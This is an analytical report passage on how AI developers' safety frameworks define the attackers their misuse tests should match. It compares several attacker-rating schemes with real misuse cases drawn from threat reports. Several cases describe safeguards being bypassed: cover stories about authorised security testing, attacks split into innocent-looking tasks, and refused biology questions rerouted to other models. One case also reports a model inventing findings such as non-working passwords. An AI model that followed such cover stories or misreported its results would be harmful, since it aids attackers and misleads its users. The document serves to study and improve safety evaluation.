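OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as both the company's public summary for the EU code and its framework under California law. For cyberattacks, the middle of its three tiers covers models that give substantial help to "small organizations", a phrase OpenAI does not define. For weapons, it uses the same novices and experts as before. The chapter on risk assessment repeats that a one-time elicitation gives only a lower bound and adds that OpenAI uses safety margins. It does not compare the testers' resources with those of the organisations,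 novices and experts in the tiers.

California's law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the framework must cover risks from models used only inside the company, and a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. In an article about its compliance, Anthropic notes that the law leaves developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. New York's RAISE Act appears to leave similar flexibility. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says both states already require safety frameworks and system cards. On these accounts, neither state prescribes how strong an attacker a developer must assume, or how hard its testers must try.

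California's penalty may even discourage developers from making precise commitments. A developer that promised to match the resources of an attacker with three months and $1 million could be fined if its testers had only two months. If it had promised "appropriate" effort, a violation would be much harder to prove, especially since, according to the same assessment of frameworks, it is still legally unclear what counts as one.

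### Can anyone check the wording?

Zhang's central criticism is that a test can be realistic only in relation to a particular attacker. If a policy does not describe the attacker, nobody can check its promise of realism. Zhang asks what makes someone an expert, what "well-resourced" means, and where low skill ends and medium skill begins.

Such questions affect the results. Testers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and Zhang asks whether 5 or 100 attempts better reflect what an attacker can sustain. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 per cent of its attempts at a hacking task, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success is

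1 − 0.97^k

This is 14 per cent for 5 attempts and 95 per cent for 100. The same model would be well below a 50 per cent threshold against an attacker who makes 5 attempts and far above it against one who makes 100. The label "well-resourced" does not specify which attacker testers should imitate.

Publishing exact attacker profiles could help attackers. Zhang accepts that secrecy about tests may keep dangerous information from spreading, and Anthropic reserves the right to redact its Risk Reports where publication could help someone cause harm. This risk is a good reason to withhold which step in making a weapon the model helps with, or which route the company considers most likely to succeed, but a much weaker reason to withhold the attacker's assumed budget. Magic's policy reveals that the company worries about people with $1 million, which is of little use in an attack. Developers can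 show sensitive details to outside reviewers. Anthropic's current policy provides for such reviews but requires them only in limited cases, such as when a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research.

The better reply is that exact figures can give a false sense of precision. Magic's $1 million buys more useful AI work now than it did in July 2024, so the same figure describes a stronger attacker every year. Anthropic's experience also supports this reply. It found that its original three-month testing schedule pushed teams to test often rather than well, and concluded that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks. A company whose policy specifies one attacker might also test carefully against that attacker and neglect a slightly different one.

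These are reasons to revise a profile regularly and treat it as an example, but they don't justify leaving it out. Anthropic's footnote about millions of dollars and recent PhDs is roughly this kind of example, since it gives readers a sense of scale and isn't presented as an exact boundary. A developer could also keep its policy general and publish the assumed attacker's time, money and skills with each model's test results, where outdated figures would do less damage.

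Outside raters have given the policies low marks overall. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 47 per cent. The median score for risk identification, which includes modelling how a risk turns into harm, was 16 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept.

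Microsoft's 75 per cent for matching attackers' elicitation is therefore a high mark. But the raters scored only whether the document contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. This helps explain how Microsoft scored so well without defining "well-resourced". Anthropic's 34 per cent dates from 2025, when its policy still contained the rule about realistic attackers, so its score on that criterion would probably be lower today. The raters accept that vague wording may be practical while the science is uncertain, but they conclude that the frameworks are better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

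## How can an attacker's resources be specified so that a test can match them?

Security engineers dealt with vaguely described attackers long before AI developers did. No firewall keeps out everyone, so makers and buyers need a way to state how much effort a break-in should take. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for testing security products, converts that effort into points. RAND sorts attacks into five tiers by headcount, time and budget, and Zhang rates attackers on six attributes. Any of these methods could replace a label like "well-resourced" with something testers can check, though only Zhang's was designed for the misuse of AI models.

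### Adding up the effort of an attack

In a Common Criteria evaluation, a laboratory looks for ways to attack a product and rates the "attack potential" of each, which is the effort needed to find the weakness, develop a method and carry it out. The laboratory scores five factors and adds up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a fortnight 2; a month 4; two months 7; three 10; four 13; five 15; six 17; longer 19 |
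| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; shared under a non-disclosure agreement 3; limited to certain teams at the developer 7; known to a few individuals 11 |
| Window of opportunity (access to the product) | Unlimited or not needed 0; less than a day 1; less than a month 4; a month or more 10; too short for the attack: not exploitable |
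| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

A total of up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and anything more is beyond High. The developer chooses which level of attacker the product should resist. If the developer chooses Moderate, the product fails when evaluators find a working attack worth 19 points or less. They report an attack worth 20 points as a remaining weakness, but the product can still pass.

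The official methodology includes an example attack on a system that users unlock with a four- to six-digit number. No digit may repeat, and the system rejects runs such as 7654. If a user picks four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, minus 14 runs, which leaves 5,026. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without locking it. Finding the number takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. A layman could do this within a week (1 point) using public knowledge and standard equipment (0 points), for a total of 1. The attack is trivial even with the extra point that the methodology's own table should add for "easy" access to the terminal.

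Developers can use the same table to describe the attacker they have in mind. Magic's policy, for example, describes a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. The three months are worth 10 points and proficiency is worth 3. Knowledge and access add nothing if public knowledge is enough and access is unlimited. The computing power could count as specialised equipment, like the hundreds of linked PCs that the methodology gives as an example, or as bespoke equipment because it is so expensive. The attacker rates as Moderate, with 17 points, if the equipment is specialised, and as High, with 20, if it is bespoke.

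Time counts for more than any other factor, yet most AI safety policies leave it out. A layman who needs more than six months scores 19 (Moderate), while a team of experts from several fields that needs a day scores 8 (Basic).

Evaluators can often rate a six-month attack without spending six months on it, because once they know the method, they can estimate how long the rest would take. This approach transfers only partly to AI testing. Testers with a week can estimate the cost of running a known scaffold a thousand more times, but they can't easily estimate what a scaffold that nobody has written yet would achieve.

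The points also depend on the type of product. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, compares the general scale with the one for smartcards, where evaluators score finding an attack and carrying it out separately. Spending more than four months finding an attack adds 6 points, and spending that long carrying it out adds 10. A similar split would suit AI models, since one skilled person might spend months on a scaffold that others can use in an afternoon.

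### When the assumed attacker is too weak

A points table helps only if the chosen attacker is strong enough. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, a study of how Common Criteria evaluations fail, finds that many certificates assume an attacker with only Basic potential. The United States has dropped graded assurance levels and now tests each type of product against a fixed set of requirements. In these evaluations, testers search public sources for known flaws and check whether an attacker with Basic potential could exploit them. A buyer who learns that a product passed "vulnerability analysis" may instead imagine experts attacking it for weeks. Patel, a former evaluator, argues that products important enough to need a certificate attract stronger attackers than that Basic one.

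Spending more time and money on the evaluation as a whole does not solve this. Common Criteria evaluations routinely take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, far more than a week of outside AI testing. But vulnerability analysis is only one part of that work, and its depth depends on the evaluator's skill and the time left. The vendor also chooses the laboratory, which gives the laboratory little commercial reason to search more thoroughly.

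Assuming a strong attacker does not guarantee a good test either. Researchers found a serious cryptographic flaw, ROCA, in chips certified as resistant to High attack potential. Others defeated a certified PIN-entry device by cutting a hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to an internal line. That attack needed hardly any equipment, but nobody had thought of it during the evaluation. Patel relies on published cases, does not estimate how common such failures are, and notes that this is the area furthest from Patel's own laboratory experience. Still, the cases show that AI testers could match an attacker's budget exactly and miss an attack that needs few resources, which the attacker then finds.

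### RAND's five tiers

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights (a model's learned parameters) takes a simpler approach, combining skill, staff, time, money and existing infrastructure into one scale of "operational capacity", or OC. Google DeepMind's policy uses this scale for security.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
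| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top priorities of the most capable states |

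These figures show which attackers a test could match. METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring system took one person three weeks, roughly an OC2 effort in time and headcount. An OC4 operation with 100 people working for a year takes around 25,000 working days, fifty times as many as Apollo Research's team will spend at OpenAI.

Each tier describes the resources of a single operation, not its sponsor's total resources. A state with a budget of billions can still run an OC3 operation, and most states will not commit their best people to every target. A tier therefore specifies how much attackers would spend on a particular aim, whereas a label such as "state actor" only specifies who they are.

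It also means that testers need to know how many operations to expect. RAND asked experts to score how likely one operation from each tier was to succeed with each of 38 methods of attack, and warned that many attempts make at least one success more likely. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is

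1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 per cent

The same reasoning applies to novices who use an AI model. A developer cannot tell from a profile of one novice whether to worry about ten such people or ten thousand.

The main limitation of these tiers is that RAND made them for the theft of a model's weights. Its attackers are mostly experts in information security and espionage, and they have to get past a company's defences. Somebody who misuses a released model may not need to steal anything. A hundred skilled hackers might know no virology, and RAND's scale has no tier for a microbiologist with a laboratory and $500. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also applies the tiers to theft, in this case of research techniques. The experts consulted for that paper thought that some methods, such as using exposed passwords, were feasible even for OC1 attackers, because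 these methods depend mainly on the defender's mistakes.

Budgets are least reliable for describing state attackers. A state that has already built its hacking tools can reuse them at little extra cost, so RAND warns against judging such an attacker by the full price of an attack. The experts also agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower tiers, and their scores represent a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average.

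### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang specifies each resource separately, so an attacker can have plenty of one and little of another. The scheme has 29 tiers across six attributes.

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts through existing interfaces | Runs own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Changes a model's weights | Invents new methods |
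| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None | Knows concepts, follows protocols | Some specific expertise, can plan | Works and troubleshoots alone | Mastery |
| Organisational capacity (C) | Individual or up to 4 people | About 4–12, informal leadership | 12–30, defined roles | 30–100, central command | 100 or more, lasting institution |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available | Restricted or institutional access | Own purpose-built facilities | Large-scale facilities | (no fifth tier) |
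| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under 24 hours | 1 day to 1 week | 1 week to 1 month | 1–6 months | Over 6 months |

Infrastructure means what attackers already have, and financial capacity means what they could still buy. The tiers for money and time are based on records of past plots and intrusions, while most of the other tiers adapt existing theories of expertise and terrorist organisation. A profile gives one tier for each attribute, or a range of tiers where the attacker's level is uncertain. Using single tiers allows 12,500 combinations.

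Zhang's first example is a radicalised graduate researcher, coded [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]. The researcher has graduate training in microbiology, works alone with access to a shared university laboratory, and has pursued the plan for several months. They have little money and have used AI only through consumer products. Because they already know much of the science, a quiz on biological facts would be a poor measure of the danger. Zhang suggests testing whether the model can help with planning and practical obstacles, using participants with a PhD or postdoctoral experience instead of second-year undergraduates.

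The second example is a criminal group of five, coded [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]. They want quick money, rent their infrastructure, buy hacking tools, and are fairly good with AI, but know little about their target. The model could help them most by filling gaps in their knowledge, so testers should measure whether it speeds up research on a target and lets less skilled people carry out particular attacks. Zhang also suggests running several connected sessions, since a group can divide the work and return to it.

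A test designed for the researcher would be a poor test of the group, and vice versa. A single score would make the two look similar, because the researcher's tier numbers add up to 13 and the group's to 15.

### From a profile to test settings

Zhang links each attribute to a choice testers must make. Technical sophistication determines the elicitation methods, from simple prompting for a basic attacker to fine-tuning for an expert. Organisational capacity determines whether participants work alone or divide the work. To account for prior knowledge, testers can give the model or participant the steps the attacker could already manage, so that failing one of those steps doesn't hide useful help with a later one.

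The table below applies this to the two examples. The task types and participants largely follow Zhang, and the remaining settings are one way to read the codes.

| Setting | Graduate researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Individuals with a PhD or postdoctoral experience in microbiology | Teams of five who use AI well but know little about the target |
| Main task | Planning a project and solving practical problems | Researching a target and learning unfamiliar methods |
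| Session length | Repeated sessions over one to six months | Several connected sessions within a week |
| Tools | A chat interface or a local model; ordinary university equipment | Custom workflows, rented servers, purchased hacking tools |
| Training the model | None | None by the group itself |
| Spending limit | $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |

Evaluators can convert the spending limit into a budget of tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge. Zhang gives a price of $3 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. At that price, if one attempt at a task uses two million output tokens and other costs are negligible, each attempt costs $6. The researcher could afford 166 attempts, and the group could afford more than 8,000 even at the bottom of its range.

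This helps answer Zhang's question about whether testers should allow 5 attempts or 100. The model in the earlier example, which succeeds 3 per cent of the time, has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 166 attempts. So even an attacker in the lowest money band could justify many more attempts than testers might expect.

Repeated attempts are useful only if the attacker can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer usually learns at once whether an attempt worked. An attacker working in biology may have to test each promising protocol in a laboratory, and could run out of time or materials after a handful. For biology, testers should limit the number of answers the attacker could check, not just the number the model could generate. They should also fix the budget in dollars and recalculate how many tokens it buys for each model, because token prices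 change quickly.

Session length is harder to match. Researchers can run a one-week study of the criminal group within many of the evaluation windows described earlier, if they have recruited participants in advance. A study of the graduate researcher would take one to six months. Participants also need time to get used to the set-up, so researchers may learn little from the first hours of a short session about what participants could do later.

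### Comparing testers with attackers

Testers can rate themselves on the same scale. For example, an outside team of six with skilled specialists, permission to fine-tune the model, access to a university laboratory, $200,000 and one week would have the profile [S4, P4, C2, I2, F3, T2].

The team matches or exceeds the graduate researcher in everything except time, so its result gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on what the researcher could achieve. A longer window would improve the test most, since more money or more experts would only add to advantages the team already has.

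The team falls short of the criminal group only on infrastructure, where the group is coded as tier 3. That code seems to be a mistake, because Zhang defines tier 3 as facilities the attackers control themselves, and this group rents its infrastructure, which fits tier 2. If the group is coded as tier 2, the team matches it on every attribute. A week of testing might then be enough to match the group but too little to match the lone researcher, even though the group has at least fifty times as much money.

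An attacker and a test team with the same code can still have very different resources. The third money tier runs from $50,000 to $1 million, so the gang could have five times the team's $200,000 and still be in the same tier. To be safe, testers need to match the top of each tier. The highest tiers for money and time have no upper limit, so testers who choose them still need to specify an amount.

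Zhang proposes that developers put these profiles in their safety policies and explain in each system card how the tests addressed all six attributes. An independent body would check both documents and keep a public register of the profiles, with dates showing that developers chose them before seeing the results. Without a registered profile, a developer whose model helped experts but not novices could choose a profile covering only novices after seeing the results. Medical researchers register their plans for a similar reason.

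### Judgement and trade-offs

Assigning the codes takes judgment, even though they look objective. Zhang codes the graduate researcher as S2, the tier for people who run their own models, but describes someone who has used only basic consumer interfaces, which is S1. If even Zhang's codes can fail to fit the descriptions, two developers could easily code the same attacker differently. A useful next step would be to have several people code the same cases independently and measure how often they agree.

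The boundaries between tiers are also judgements. The Common Criteria methodology describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and says they may need adjusting for different technologies. Zhang calls the top money tier preliminary because so few cases support it. The scales are still useful, since a rough figure that outsiders can challenge is better than a label like "well-resourced", but a result close to a boundary deserves little confidence.

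Zhang assigns each attribute separately, but attackers can exchange one resource for another. They can hire an expert if they have money, or use extra time to make up for a lack of it. The criminal group, for example, cannot change a model's weights itself, but it has at least $50,000 and could pay someone to do it, or download an open-weight model that a stranger has already modified. A test that followed the group's profile literally would leave out fine-tuning and so underestimate the group.

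The Common Criteria allows for such exchanges by rating an attack according to the least demanding combination of resources that would work. If a layman could carry out an attack in two months (7 points) or an expert could do it in a day (6 points), the rating is based on the expert's route. AI testers could similarly fix the attacker's starting skills, money and deadline, then let participants choose how to use them. The testers would have to justify any rule against buying help or using other people's tools by showing that the real attacker could not do so.

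The scores also omit motivation, as do Zhang's six attributes, although it affects the resources an attacker brings. According to the methodology, a highly motivated attacker will probably acquire more skill and equipment, while a capable but indifferent one may not use what they have. Testers can partly allow for motivation by specifying what the attacker would spend on the particular plan, as RAND does, instead of what the attacker owns. The likely amount depends on who actually attempts such attacks.

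## How do real malicious users compare with the assumed attacker?

Much of the public evidence about who attempts such attacks comes from threat reports, in which AI developers describe people they have caught misusing their models. The reports seldom include an attacker's budget, but they often include how many people took part, how long they worked and who seemed to be backing them. These details are enough for a rough comparison with the attackers that safety policies assume.

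### People working alone

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes one of the first detailed cases. A single criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and demand payment for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude looked for weakly protected networks, collected passwords, sorted the stolen files, worked out how much to demand and drafted the ransom notes. Demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 but occasionally higher. The criminal gave Claude a list of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing, but left many decisions to it, such as which data to take.

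Others in the same report were less skilled. A ransomware seller in the UK charged $400 to $1,200 for malware that the seller apparently could not have written or repaired without Claude. North Korean workers who had used false identities to get remote jobs at Western technology companies seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email unaided, although their government used to spend years training such workers. They had state backing but little ability of their own, so the label "state actor" would have been a poor guide to what they could do.

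By 2026, people working alone were attempting more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking political activist who targeted 42 organisations that spring, including European parties, media outlets and think-tanks, and broke into at least 14. With Claude's help, the activist exploited an undocumented flaw in common website software. They also built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people connected with a political movement.

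The activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that paying customers use to connect to a model. Stolen keys are a problem for any test that limits spending to what the attacker owns. Zhang's scheme might put the activist in the lowest money tier, and a test based on that profile would allow less than $1,000 of model use, but the activist could use as much as the victims' accounts allowed. Criminals associated with the extortion group ShinyHunters also used one victim's stolen key for about three weeks.

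### A real counterpart to Magic's undergraduate

In 2026, Anthropic reported on hackers similar to the talented undergraduate in Magic's policy. They were a Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha, that included two undergraduates from a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another.

The group targeted about fifty organisations. It broke into an education company and a retailer, and took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Claude agents searched for unknown flaws in security products around the clock, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on the group's own copies of the products. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Thirteen other agents collected public documents, including US military and government pages, on a schedule.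 The group's members mainly built these systems, used the results and stepped in during break-ins.

The case suggests that a lone student is too weak a model of the attacker, because the group divided up the work, shared tools and kept records so that a new session could continue where the last one had stopped. It doesn't show whether such people could break critical infrastructure, which was Magic's worry, because an education company and a retailer are easier targets than a power grid.

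### State-backed hackers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known state case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a campaign by what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The hackers chose the targets, persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and approved the major steps. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

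The group's main strength was organisation. It relied mostly on open-source security software, which it connected through a custom framework that divided each attack into harmless-looking tasks. It also seems to have passed its access on to other teams. It had to check Claude's results carefully, because the model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work.

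Other state-linked groups have been more patient. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic described an apparently Chinese attacker who used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese infrastructure and seems to have compromised major telecoms companies and government databases. A Russian espionage group described in the September 2026 report targeted more than 20 organisations, with a focus on Ukraine. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and kept rebuilding the malware until they no longer did. The human operators mainly refined the automated workflows when needed.

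In January 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models, mostly for research, translation and fixing code, without gaining new abilities. By November, the group was describing malicious programs that send requests to a model while they run, including one that Russian military hackers had used in Ukraine.

OpenAI also saw no evidence in October 2025 that attackers were getting novel offensive abilities from its models, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). The new software flaws that the activist and the Changsha group exploited in 2026 suggest that this finding is out of date. But Anthropic says that none of its 2026 cyber cases depended on an entirely new kind of attack, and that the change was mainly in cost and speed.

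### Influence campaigns

People also did much of the work in the two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed in October 2026. Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees wrote much of what the centre published, apparently without knowing who they were working for. The operatives used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that they also used it to update their bosses. The Iranian network used seven invented journalists and nearly 100 articles. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it posted more after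 the US-Iran war began that year.

An operation with staff, a cover organisation and managers who expect reports is better organised than most attackers described in safety policies. But it doesn't match any of them, because the policies set misuse thresholds only for weapons and cyberattacks.

The effects of such campaigns are often small. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough to draw official denials, but a Chinese campaign against American data centres, which OpenAI exposed in June 2026, did not appear to shift public opinion. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, and Anthropic found little sign that real people were interested in them.

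### Weapons and biology

Anthropic also found a group of engineers in northern Yemen who were developing a guided rocket and two longer-range missiles. They used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, with one writing guidance code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. They test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The policies compared earlier do not cover this group either, because the weapons thresholds in those policies concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

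Anthropic's five biology cases involve working scientists. In one, a platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic discovered the platform after blocking a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. It banned the accounts in May 2026. The operator was back within days and changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

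In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's filters restricted this work to its weakest models, and the company judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with analysis and study design.

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and much of the same research could lead to vaccines or drugs. If one of them did intend harm, the closest policy descriptions would be OpenAI's "expert" or the "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" in Anthropic's April 2026 policy. None of the five was a novice, the type of attacker discussed most in the policies.

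The table below matches some of these cases to the policies. The reports contain too little about each person's training for an exact match.

| Case | People | Known duration | Closest policy description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion (2025) | One criminal | About a month | "moderately skilled" (Amazon) |
| Ransomware sales (2025) | One seller | Since at least January 2025 | "low-skilled" (Microsoft) |
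| Vietnamese infrastructure (2025) | Apparently Chinese state-linked | Nine months | "well-resourced state actors" (Google DeepMind) |
| Espionage against 30 organisations (2025) | Chinese state-sponsored group | Several days or more | "well-resourced state actors" (Google DeepMind) |
| Political hacking (2026) | One activist | About a month | "moderately skilled" (Amazon) |
| Search for software flaws (2026) | Small group with two undergraduates | A month or more | Talented undergraduate (Magic) |
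| Bird flu research (2026) | One researcher at an institution | Several weeks | "expert" (OpenAI), if harm was the aim |

### Money and time in older attacks

AI developers rarely know what an attacker spent, so evidence about spending comes mainly from older attacks. Emilie Oftedal of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment studied how jihadist cells paid for forty plots in Europe between 1994 and 2013. About three-quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000, and members often paid from their own wages and savings. Those cells would fall into the lowest two of Zhang's five money tiers.

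Preparation times vary more. In the American Terrorism Study, a database drawn from US federal court cases, environmental extremists often prepared an attack within days or weeks, while international terrorists tended to take months. Both sets of records mainly concern attacks with bombs, guns or fire, so they are a weak guide to what somebody would spend on a biological weapon, which takes far more research and practice.

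For computer intrusions, the usual measure of attackers' time is dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, put the worldwide median at 416 days in 2011 and 11 days in 2024. Better detection explains part of the fall, but so does ransomware, since extortionists announce themselves. When victims learned of a break-in from the attacker, the median was 5 days. Spies can stay much longer. In 2025, Google described intrusions by a suspected Chinese group that had gone undetected for 393 days on average. Dwell time understates the time attackers spend because it leaves out their work before the break-in.

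The best-documented case of a private group with far greater resources is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement. In the early 1990s it had around 10,000 members in Japan, assets that some estimates put as high as $1 billion, and a core of science graduates. It worked on biological and chemical weapons for about five years. Members tried to make and spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but are not known to have killed anyone with either. The anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

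The chemical programme got further. Aum spent roughly $30 million on it and built a factory to make sarin, a nerve agent, by the tonne, but the factory never reached that scale. Members used smaller batches to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Aum would be in Zhang's top tier for both money and time, yet it failed at most of what it tried, partly because of poor management and secrecy. This is somewhat reassuring about well-funded groups. But Aum was weak in biology, and a capable model may help most when a group has money and patience but lacks that skill. In the earlier notation, Aum's r was large in most respects, but its B(r), what it could do without a model, was low. Evaluators who treated every well-funded group as a team of experts would miss such an attacker.

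### Are the threat models too pessimistic?

Most known misusers are less capable than the strongest attackers described in the policies. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 per cent had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5 per cent had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, the activity most closely associated with a high risk score. Terrorists have usually had small budgets, and Aum failed to produce a working biological weapon despite its wealth.

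A few attackers, however, are more patient and better organised than many policies assume, chiefly in cyber operations. The campaign against Vietnam, for example, lasted nine months, while Magic's assumed attacker is an undergraduate with three months. The banned platform for virologists is a similar example of persistence in biology, though there is no proof of harmful intent.

Both readings can be true, since they concern different people. A developer whose policy covers only novices can take some comfort from how many misusers are clumsy, while one that makes claims about expert or state attackers has to account for the few capable ones. Anthropic is unusual in that most of the attacks it describes in detail involve hackers, but its safety policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

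The distinction between weak and strong attackers may also be becoming less useful. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of their study to 56 per cent in the second. An attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. However, better detection may explain part of the rise, and the score measures how worrying an account is, not whether its attacks succeeded.

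Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases only partly support this. One of the Changsha students had already worked in security, the Yemeni engineers had expertise in their hardware, and ShinyHunters was known for large data thefts. More importantly, nobody measured what these people could have done without Claude, so the cases can't show how much it helped them.

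Even some of the weaker attackers had more time than many testers. The extortionist and the activist each worked for about a month. Comparing working time exaggerates the gap, because attackers spend much of their time on their victims rather than on getting better results from the model. The Changsha group did both, since its agent teams, saved records and testing loops were a form of elicitation. To imitate the group, testers would have to build a similar setup, or at least start from one of the free attack frameworks that several of the 2026 attackers used.

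### Who is missing from the reports

Threat reports cover only people whom a developer noticed, investigated and chose to write about. Anthropic found the nine-month Vietnam campaign through ad hoc searching and could easily have found it later or not at all. Careful attackers are harder to catch, so the reports probably include too few of them. For example, Claude refused nine out of ten of an Iranian malware developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards in the 2026 report worked less consistently when the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

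Selection also biases the evidence in the other direction. Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues used a broader set, but included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which may favour people who did more with the model. They also counted each account as one attacker, but one man spreading fake news in Bangladesh used 29 accounts.

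A simple calculation shows how much uneven detection could matter. Suppose a developer catches 60 per cent of campaigns by unskilled attackers and 20 per cent of campaigns by skilled ones, and its records contain 90 unskilled and 10 skilled campaigns. The true numbers are then

90 / 0.6 = 150 unskilled and 10 / 0.2 = 50 skilled

In this illustration, skilled attackers make up 10 per cent of the records but 25 per cent of the actual total. No developer has published the detection rates needed to make this correction with real figures.

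Readers also depend on the company's account of events, and a developer has reasons to emphasise both how serious the threat is and how well it responded. The November 2025 espionage report named no victims and included no technical traces that outsiders could look for. The September 2026 report improved on this considerably by including such traces for many of its cases. Outsiders can sometimes confirm a case in other ways. For example, OpenAI linked a supposed research body called the International Burke Institute to a Russian operation. The Council on Foreign Relations then found that at least three of its own current and former experts appeared on the institute's website, though none had heard of the institute.

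The largest gap concerns open-weight models, because somebody who runs one on their own computer leaves no record with its developer. Some cases are hints that attackers do this or soon could. A Chinese military researcher whom Anthropic banned was running another model on an internal network alongside Claude, and the Yemeni group had built simulation software that did not need Claude at all. The malware that Russian hackers used in Ukraine sent its requests to Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, but Qwen was running on another company's servers, and investigators learned of its use by examining the malware. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, so each developer may see only part of a campaign.

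Two kinds of evidence would help correct for this. Developers could hire teams of known skill to misuse the live service under controlled conditions, without warning the staff who look for abuse, and publish how many teams the staff caught at each skill level. That would supply the detection rates missing from the calculation above. Developers could also investigate a random sample of accounts in depth. Anthropic came fairly close to this when it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, which is more informative than five alarming cases.

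Comparing independent lists would give a rough estimate of how many campaigns nobody has found. Suppose a developer knows of n₁ campaigns that used its model, firms that investigate break-ins know of n₂, and m campaigns appear on both lists. If each list is an independent sample, the total is about

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

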